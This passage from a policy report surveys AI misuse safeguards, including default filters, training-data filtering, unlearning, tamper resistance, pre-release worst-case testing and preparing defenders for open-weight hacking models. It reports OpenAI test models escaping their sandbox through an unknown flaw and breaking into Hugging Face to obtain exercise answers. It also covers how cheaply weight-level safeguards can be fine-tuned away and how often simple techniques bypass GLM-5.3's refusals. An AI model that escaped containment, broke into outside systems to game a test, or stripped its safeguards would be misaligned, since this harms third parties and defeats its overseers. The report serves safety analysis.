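Account security gives a more direct comparison. A password is much safer with a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Microsoft had recommended this to business customers for years, but its *Cyber Signals* report (2022) found that only 22 per cent of those using its identity service had strong protection of this kind in December 2021. In October 2019, the company had started to switch on "security defaults" for new customers. These settings require all users to register a second proof and administrators to use it at each sign-in, and they block older sign-in methods that don't support it. Organisations with the defaults had 80 per cent less account compromise than Microsoft's customers overall, according to *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) by Alex Weinert, who led identity security at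 the company.

That figure doesn't come from an experiment, so part of the difference may reflect who keeps the defaults. Large organisations often turn them off because they write their own rules, and they also attract more skilled attackers. The size of the effect is still plausible, because Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023), also at Microsoft, estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that a second proof of identity reduces the risk of compromise by 99 per cent.

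Safeguards on AI differ from both precedents. Encryption works the same way on every site, and almost no honest site owner loses anything by using it. An AI filter has to infer a user's purpose from text, so it will sometimes stop an honest user, who then has a reason to turn it off or leave. Someone who wants help with malware can also avoid the filter by choosing a model without one, whereas someone who steals passwords can't turn off the second proof of identity on a victim's account.

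Encryption also protects data only in transit. A fraudulent shop can get a free certificate and still steal the card numbers its customers send. The comparison therefore supports default safeguards against dangers that look the same everywhere, such as a stolen password or a request for a nerve agent. It gives much less support for defaults where the danger depends on what the deployer is doing.

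### Free classifiers for people who run their own models

Someone who runs downloaded weights gets none of the host's safeguards and has to add their own filters. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier in two sizes. It takes a policy in plain language along with the text to be checked, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict with its reasons, whereas most classifiers learn one fixed set of rules in training. A games company can use it to forbid discussion of cheating without training its own classifier. OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may still do better on a difficult subject, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

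Mistral's Shieldstral, released in the summer of 2026, also applies plain-language rules to both text and images. Mistral says it matches models seven times its size, The Next Web reported. Size matters to a small deployer because a filter that needs its own expensive machine can cost as much as the model it protects. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion weights and needs a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it could easily be larger than a clinic's own assistant.

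ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that tries to make such tools easier to adopt. It started in February 2025 with about $27 million from backers including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. It maintains free software for finding and reviewing harmful content, worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, and runs a community where users compare results. These comparisons are needed because François and colleagues found few tests of safety tools for images or for languages other than English.

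There is little public evidence of how many small deployers use any of this. Download counts wouldn't show this, because they include researchers and automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. OpenAI's early testers included Discord and SafetyKit, which sells content moderation. Unlike the clinic, both already had people who could write a policy and judge the results.

A free classifier is therefore closer to a free certificate before WordPress.com installed it for everyone, because deployers still have to install it themselves. It would become a default safeguard if the popular programs for running downloaded models came with it switched on. Anyone could still remove it, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* considers such filters useful against accidents and unskilled misuse, which many laggards with open-weight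 models need help preventing.

### When a default drives away a defender

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how a default can hurt the people it should protect. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then collected credentials and moved through several groups of computers. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that most of its 17,600 actions failed.

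To reconstruct what had happened, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading AI models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they finished in hours what would usually take days.

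Hugging Face didn't yet know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing its models' hacking ability on a collection of exercises called ExploitGym, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models also lacked the automatic review of actions that OpenAI's products have. Hugging Face's staff thus couldn't remove the safeguards they faced, even though an expert developer had removed those on the attacking models.

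The blocks were probably errors by the providers' own standards. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, but Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless activities that its hacking filters for Fable 5 should allow. It attributes blocks of these activities to a "safety margin", which makes the filter stop anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Widening the margin stops more attackers but also blocks more of the people investigating them.

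David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, took the case as proof that safeguards weaken American defence and competitiveness. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that open models let defenders work without asking permission. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. In its own disclosure, the company was more cautious and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

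This one case doesn't show how often filters turn defenders away. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face vetted access to models with fewer restrictions, and such access solves the problem for organisations that apply before they need it. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Few small hospitals could do this. They would depend on a security contractor having done it, and every contractor that switches to an unfiltered model leaves the leading developers able to see less of the legitimate work.

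### The factory-gate fallacy

Even a filter that never made a mistake would miss dangers that arise from how a deployer uses a model. The cybersecurity practitioner whose essay on safety at deployers came up in the discussion of hiring uses the term **factory-gate fallacy** for the belief that safety work is finished once the developer has made the model. The essay's main argument is that accidents often come from interactions between a system and its surroundings, and many of these interactions don't exist until somebody uses the system. For example, the developer of a model used in a hospital can't see the patients or the shortcuts that busy nurses take.

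One precedent is the American banking guidance of 2011, which divided responsibility for a model among three groups: the people who own and use it, independent staff who test it, and internal auditors. The same model can pose a much larger risk at a bank that relies on it alone to decide who gets a loan than at one that treats its score as one factor among several. The other precedent is "shared responsibility" in cloud computing, where the provider secures the machines and the customer secures what it puts on them. The customer can pay somebody else to do its part but remains accountable for it.

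The practitioner also cites a 2026 survey by Sinch, a company that sells communication software. Of the organisations with AI agents that talk to customers, 74 per cent had shut one down or gone back to an earlier version. The share was 81 per cent among those with the most developed oversight. The essay presents this as a sign that competent organisations notice failures others miss. That may be right, but organisations with more oversight may also run more agents or use them for harder tasks.

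The usual objection is that small deployers will never have this competence. A clinic can justify only a few hours of a security specialist's time a week, and AI would get a fraction of that. The essay proposes scaling the requirement, so that a system encountered by fewer than a thousand people a week would need only one part-time person with the authority to stop it. Small deployers could afford this, but a receptionist could have that authority without knowing what to look for.

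The history of shared responsibility also supports the reply. Files in Amazon's storage service were private by default, but customers kept making them public by mistake. In 2018 Amazon added a setting to prevent this, which customers were responsible for turning on. In April 2023 it turned the setting on by default for all new storage.

The essay and its critics disagree only about who should look for mistakes in ordinary use when the deployer can't. The essay accepts that protection against dangers such as biological weapons has to come from developers' controls, because no deployer could repair the damage. Its critics don't need to claim that a filter can judge medical urgency.

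### A hospital triage tool

A hospital that uses a hosted model to sort patients' messages by urgency shows where the line falls.

| Hazard | Would the host's defaults catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the tool to ask for help with a poison | Usually, through refusals or filters |
| A message contains hidden instructions to rank it first | Sometimes, if a filter for such attacks is on |
| A filter blocks a message about suicide | No, the default itself causes the failure |
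| The tool underrates one group's symptoms | No, each answer looks normal |
| A new version of the model sorts differently | No, though the host can announce the change |
| Nobody opens the "routine" folder until Monday | No, the model isn't involved |

Microsoft's standard filter should let through a message from a patient who describes self-harm and asks for help, because its definitions place that at low severity. A message that asks about a lethal method belongs at high severity, so Azure would return an error instead of an urgency rating. If the tool's programmers haven't planned for such errors, the most urgent messages may never reach a nurse. The filter may also work less well in some patients' languages, because Microsoft specifically trained and tested it in only eight. The simple remedy is for the tool to put every blocked message at the top of a person's list, but this has to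 come from somebody who knows what the tool is for.

The defaults could come from the tool's supplier instead of the model's developer. A company that sells triage software to hundreds of hospitals and clinics can afford expertise that none of the clinics has. Before delivery, it could turn on logging, add an instruction to pass doubtful cases to a nurse, and set the software to pick a random sample of messages rated "routine" each day for a nurse to check.

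The supplier could also find patterns of error that a single site would miss. Suppose a nurse checks 100 "routine" messages a week and a tenth of them come from elderly patients. If 4 per cent of those messages were wrongly rated, against 1 per cent of everyone else's, the nurse would find about two errors in elderly patients' messages every five weeks, too few to reveal a pattern. Across 300 sites, the weekly samples would contain about 120 errors in 3,000 messages from elderly patients and 270 in 27,000 from everyone else. The supplier would need only the counts, so the patients' messages could stay at the sites.

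Nurses would still have to do the checking, and a busy hospital could skip it or switch it off. The sample also can't show what happens after the sorting, such as a weekend when nobody opens the folder. But nurses already have the medical knowledge they need to read 20 messages a day, and they don't need to know how to evaluate an AI model.

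## Safeguards built into the weights

Unlike a hosted service's filters and monitoring, safeguards built into the weights come with every copy of the model and need no effort from the deployer. But anyone who has the weights can change them.

The strength such a safeguard needs depends on who changes the weights. To prevent accidents, it only has to survive ordinary fine-tuning by a well-meaning firm like Harvey. To stop a misuser without technical skill, it has to take more money, time or effort to remove than that person will put in. To stop a skilled team with its own computing power, it would have to survive repeated, deliberate attempts at removal. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can do that, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes all of them. They think a developer can only hope to make removal difficult.

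### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can remove hazardous text from the data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it and can't pass it on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training some language models with 6.9 billion weights on ordinary data and others on data without text relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched all the training data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous areas of biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checked the flagged documents and rejected those it rated as hazardous. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computing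 used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total, including many that were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer got 46 per cent of the original questions right, so they dropped those that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

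The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training withstood in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, so the filter met the standard for honest users.

Filtering the training data failed as a safeguard when the prompt contained the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the summary of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore find some of the information it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, which limits how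 much the model adds. A very capable model might add more, however, by finding and explaining sources that a novice would not understand. Adding another safeguard after pre-training helped with this problem, but no combination they tried withstood every attack.

The models were weak even by the standards of 2025, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

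Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text and misses hazardous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model to become equally good at medical text. With whole-document filtering, it needed about 30 times as much. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

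The factor of 7,000 describes how poorly the model learned medicine in pre-training, not how much harder it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many training tokens to restore the missing ability in the filtered model as in a model whose medical knowledge they had removed after training.

Most dangerous subjects also have some honest users, such as clinics that need a model with medical knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to serve these users while withholding the knowledge from others. During pre-training, the developer directs each sensitive skill into a separate module, which it can later include or leave out. One training run can then produce a complete model for vetted customers and a reduced one for publication. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results closely matched those of data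 filtering.

### Good behaviour, unlearning and resistance to retraining

Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the difference arises because a precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request.

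A developer can instead train good behaviour into a model from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how text about AI in the pre-training data affects a model's later behaviour. The improvements from better data persisted through post-training and further fine-tuning on harmless material. This is encouraging for deployers who modify a model in good faith, but the fine-tuning did not test deliberate attempts to reverse the good behaviour.

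Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. In one common method, further training scrambles the model's internal states when it processes the unwanted material and holds them steady for everything else. This takes far less compute than a new pre-training run, and a developer can do it after discovering a problem.

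*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can bring the knowledge back by accident. Unlearning may therefore fail even when no one intends misuse. For example, a law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts could restore hazardous knowledge of biology that the developer had tried to remove.

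Some developers try to train the model to resist harmful retraining. In simplified form, they look for weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

max *F*(*w* + *δ*) + *K*(*w*), where the maximum is over all changes *δ* up to a certain size.

*F* is large when the model shows knowledge it should have forgotten, and *K* is large when it has lost knowledge it should keep. *δ* is a change an attacker might make to the weights. Training repeatedly finds the most harmful small change and adjusts the weights so that this change restores as little of the forgotten knowledge as possible. An attacker who makes larger changes than the developer allowed for may still succeed.

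The best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Methods that looked robust when their inventors tested them have often failed stronger tests.

### Measuring how hard a safeguard is to remove

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Batches differ in size, so 1,000 steps in one experiment may involve far more training than 1,000 steps in another. Researchers also make different assumptions about the attacker and use different tests of success. To make results comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine attacks using the same procedures.

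The amount of data an attacker needs can be more informative than the number of training steps. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to become the main obstacle, because somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. Making the harmless stand-in data and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000. Collecting dangerous material could be harder still, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

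Retraining attacks on these safeguards have so far cost little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full retraining run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, experimented on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and the most common safeguard is filtering the training data. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left out proteins from viruses. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins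 and about as well on others, and the gap grew with model size. But much of the loss was in one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no loss when the models were tested on predicting the effects of mutations.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Larger models were harder to restore. The largest had 20 times as many weights as a mid-sized one and needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing, but restoring it still cost at most about $80. The team concluded that filtering was moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data.

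A cost barrier also shrinks over time. Suppose removing a safeguard costs $10,000 today and training costs fall by 75% each year. After three years, removal costs about $156. An attacker also never needs to spend more on removing a safeguard than on training a comparable model without it, which limits how much protection the safeguard can add.

None of these measures counts the skill required, and that requirement has probably kept many people from trying. Retraining a model means setting up machines, choosing settings and working out why a run has failed. Capable coding agents can do much of this engineering for people who lack the skill, whether they are the law firm fine-tuning a model or the misuser removing its safeguards. A hosted agent might refuse, and its developer might notice what the user is doing, but an agent that runs on downloaded weights may have neither protection. With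 such an agent's help, the misuser needs mainly data and money. A misuser without those can wait for a skilled team to publish an altered model.

### Hacking skills and very large models

Filtering has worked best in biology and medicine, where much of the hazardous knowledge is in specialised texts. Hacking knowledge is harder to isolate, because a programmer who repairs a flaw needs to understand how an attacker could use it. Hacking also relies on the general skills of reading code and using tools, which customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

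Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability when Moonshot filtered out training data on cyberattacks and cybersecurity, which suggests that filtering can reduce this ability but not remove it. Some of what remained may have come from ordinary programming data. When OpenAI's researchers tried to make one of their own models better at hacking, they found that its failures came mostly from general problems, such as poor time management and giving up too early. A developer that fixes those problems for its customers will probably also make the model better at hacking.

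Filtering had more effect on larger models in the experiments on medicine and on proteins, but the largest of those models had 3 billion weights. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Such models might learn enough from the few hazardous documents a filter misses, or work out missing facts from related ones. *DETER* (2026) raises a similar doubt about training a model against unwanted knowledge during pre-training, because a larger model might have enough capacity to retain it anyway.

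The evidence on data filtering from a model of commercial size is discouraging but weak. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss-120b and roughly halved several other collections of biology data. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that filtering had brought no "easy wins". But half of a large collection may be enough to learn from, so this result is little evidence of what a strict filter would do.

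A larger model might cost more to retrain. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If the same amount of text were enough and the cost rose in proportion to size, one retraining run would cost about $20,000 instead of $50. That would deter many unskilled misusers but not a well-funded team. The estimate is crude, because a larger model may need less text, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token.

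### Testing the worst case before release

Safeguards in the weights may not last, so a developer can test how dangerous a model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and used OpenAI's training methods to make one version as capable as possible in dangerous biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

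The biology version could search the web. It did worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On that one, it was a point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

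Training on 264 hacking exercises made little difference. The resulting model scored below o3 on every test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI had already rated o3 below its High level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss also stayed below High, even after harmful fine-tuning. Newer models have long since overtaken gpt-oss, so that conclusion offers no reassurance about today's open-weight models.

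The test may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do after modification. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple tools, and they note that training the model on the documents that had been filtered out might have restored more knowledge. But an attacker would probably have done worse than OpenAI's specialists using OpenAI's methods. Even with these limits, testing the model after deliberate modification is far more informative than counting how often the released version refuses.

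Few other developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published results from harmful fine-tuning before release. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Outsiders can run the same tests once the weights are public, but by then the developer can no longer recall the model. The UK AI Security Institute counts careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights among the most important techniques for open-weight models. Such audits can inform the decision to release a model.

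### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open-weight models as a group more dangerous. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so the company expected the release to add little risk.

This reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. The argument is especially convincing for a weak model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model, describes a test by the security company Orange Cyberdefense, which found that the model was of limited use for attacks and performed well below other common open-weight models. The developers' safety team saw no reason to block the release.

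The same reasoning can go badly wrong over many releases. Petropoulos and colleagues call the comparison a "moving target". Suppose each new model is 2 per cent more capable than the best one already available, and every developer considers that difference negligible. After 20 releases, the best model is almost 50 per cent more capable than it was at the start, although no single decision looked dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

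The comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Once one company has published a dangerous model without testing it, any later model of equal ability adds little risk and passes. Differences in testing can distort the comparison too. OpenAI gave gpt-oss harmful training before testing it but tested the competing open-weight models without such training, so those models may have been more dangerous than they appeared. In that case, gpt-oss added even less risk, but the existing risk was higher than OpenAI measured.

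Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, propose fixed limits that don't shift with what is already available. A developer would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as a specified level of danger in biology or hacking. The threshold of ability would be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't add controls later. They also want developers to review how much risk has built up over successive releases. But one company's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally dangerous model.

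### Who pays and who has a reason to

The company that pre-trains a model bears most of the cost of filtering the training data. Deployers such as clinics and law firms can't remove documents from a finished training run, and an honest firm that fine-tunes a filtered model gets the protection for free. The public also benefits, including people who have never used the model, but doesn't pay the developer for it.

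Running the filter costs little compared with training the model, but Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter has failed, and may then have to train the model again. Filtering also requires experts who can decide what to remove. A million dollars of computing for worst-case testing would be about 1 per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, before the cost of specialists. Z.ai could afford that, but a university group perhaps could not.

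Lost sales may matter more, because a developer behind the frontier attracts customers by showing how close it is to the leaders, and a filter that lowers its model's scores in biology or hacking makes it look further behind. Drug companies and security firms may choose a rival's unfiltered model. Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score anyway, so the incentive to avoid filtering is not overwhelming. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can, developers will have much less commercial reason to avoid filtering.

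Chinese developers already have legal reasons to keep forbidden political content out of their models' answers, so some probably have staff and software that they could also use to filter out hazardous biology. But *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same filtering can suppress knowledge of historical events or political views, and that manipulated public data can influence other developers' models without those developers' knowledge. Users who get a refusal at least know that a subject is off limits, but a model that never learned about an event may give no sign that anything is missing. Developers could publish what they remove, though a detailed list of hazardous documents would help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

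Shared code of this kind helps developers that lack the ability to filter. Others may be unwilling, because filtering works best when everyone does it. Someone planning harm will choose the most useful unfiltered model, so a company that filters alone loses some customers while its rivals' models remain available to the attacker. Developers are therefore most likely to voluntarily filter out narrow areas of biology that few customers need, and least likely to give up hacking skills that also make a model better at programming.

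## Using the leaders' head start

Developers behind the frontier are unlikely to keep hacking skills out of the weights they publish, so potential victims have to prepare for attackers who have those skills. The victims get some warning, because a new ability usually appears first in a leading developer's hosted model. AISI found that open-weight models reach the same level of hacking 4 to 7 months later.

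### Why prepare for a capability to spread

Some people who worry about terrorists using AI want to stop dangerous models from spreading. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of capable models and require safeguards against misuse. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts most of their reasoning. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a pathogen, and that one such attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would fail and would require very invasive surveillance.

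Toner distinguishes between controlling the most capable models and controlling a fixed level of ability. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so a government can realistically keep track of them. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, falls every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

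The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is a physical material that few can produce. An article in Lawfare applies similar reasoning to hacking. It advises governments to prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to put more effort into securing government and company systems than into restricting models.

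Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. In her account, the buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the ability is widely available. Researchers can therefore lengthen the buffer by getting better at predicting which abilities are coming, and developers can lengthen it by delaying the release of weights. Toner supports temporary delays for this reason.

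She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to work out what preparation might involve. They describe a chain of five events: a developer creates an ability, others gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Filters, refusals and restricted releases act on the first two events. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three:

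- **Avoid** the dangerous use, by making it harder or more costly to attempt.
- **Defend** against the first harm when somebody attempts it anyway.
- **Remedy** the consequences when the defence fails.

In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, steals secret documents and sells them to a foreign state. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and giving very few employees access to the documents. It can also prepare a remedy in advance by putting false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't rely on what it gets.

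The company doesn't need to know which model the attacker used, so these measures still work against someone who runs a modified model on a private machine.

### How slow defenders limit the strategy

An invented timeline shows how the buffer works for software. Suppose a leading developer's model can find a new class of flaw on day 0, and an open-weight model can do the same on day 150. The leader and its partners find the flaws by day 30 and have fixes ready by day 60. An organisation that needs 60 days to install the fixes is safe by day 120, a month before attackers gain the ability. An organisation that needs 180 days is exposed for 90 days, from day 150 to day 240.

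An organisation is exposed for *f* + *m* − *L* days, where *L* is the lag, *f* is the day the fixes are ready and *m* is the number of days the organisation takes to install them. If the result is negative, it is not exposed at all. In the table, only one quantity changes at a time.

| Change | Organisation that needs 60 days | Organisation that needs 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days to spare | Exposed for 90 days |
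| Fixes ready on day 30 instead of day 60 | 60 days to spare | Exposed for 60 days |
| Lag of 180 days instead of 150 | 60 days to spare | Exposed for 60 days |
| Installation takes half as long | 60 days to spare | Safe on the last day |

Even if the leader had fixes ready on day 0, the slower organisation would still be exposed for 30 days. Laggard defenders therefore limit this strategy much as laggard deployers limit the others. These defenders can be at risk even if they don't use AI, and a better model at a leading developer won't protect them until they install the fixes.

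The programmer who blogs as jyn thinks installation is the hard part. Critical systems often have to be updated on site, or in careful stages so that they keep running. Some, such as a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012, are so old that work on current software doesn't help them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Gordon Goldstein in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that operators of power plants and water systems often go years without updating them. The parts of these systems have to keep working together, and one failed update could set off other failures.

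Some organisations are slow to update because they lack staff, and money and hiring would help them. Others could update sooner but don't want to stop a production line, so they need deadlines or penalties. Jyn recommends public grants for security engineers and legal deadlines for fixing known flaws, based on how dangerous each flaw is. Without these measures, jyn expects cheap AI searches to produce many warnings that nobody acts on.

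The timeline also optimistically assumes that the leader finds every flaw an attacker would. An attacker who finds one the leader missed can use it against fast and slow organisations alike.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this strategy on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Goldstein reports that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a working attack the next morning. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. About 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched at the time of the announcement.

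Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon. It gave a few dozen organisations access to the model, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

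That number is a count of the flaws discovered. The protection gained depends on how many of them were fixed, and on how many organisations had installed the fixes before attackers got a comparable model.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, after its two-week delay. That was 143 days after the Mythos announcement, close to the lag in the invented timeline. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, made the ability available even to people without a data centre. Jyn estimated in September that a machine that could run it cost between $5,000 and $15,000, and noted that another group had already published a copy with its refusals removed.

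According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. Its scores on tests of its ability to build attacks more than doubled. This resembles the sudden improvement that Toner warned about, although Z.ai made it before releasing the new weights. Defenders who judge how much time they have by watching for large new training runs could therefore have less time than they expect.

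### How capable GLM-5.3 is

In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a web browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). If both models had the same number of attempts, they succeeded in 12 and 14 per cent of them, a difference small enough to be chance. The leaders no longer had a head start, at least on this task.

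Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what attackers could do, but acknowledged that the same abilities help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and earns money when customers choose a closed model over an open one. Jyn mentions this motive but thinks Anthropic is right in this case. Several organisations without the same interest have also tested the model, and their results support the claim about its abilities:

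- The US government's CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote as finding GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.
- The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

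Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, so honest companies also have reason to be careful with it.

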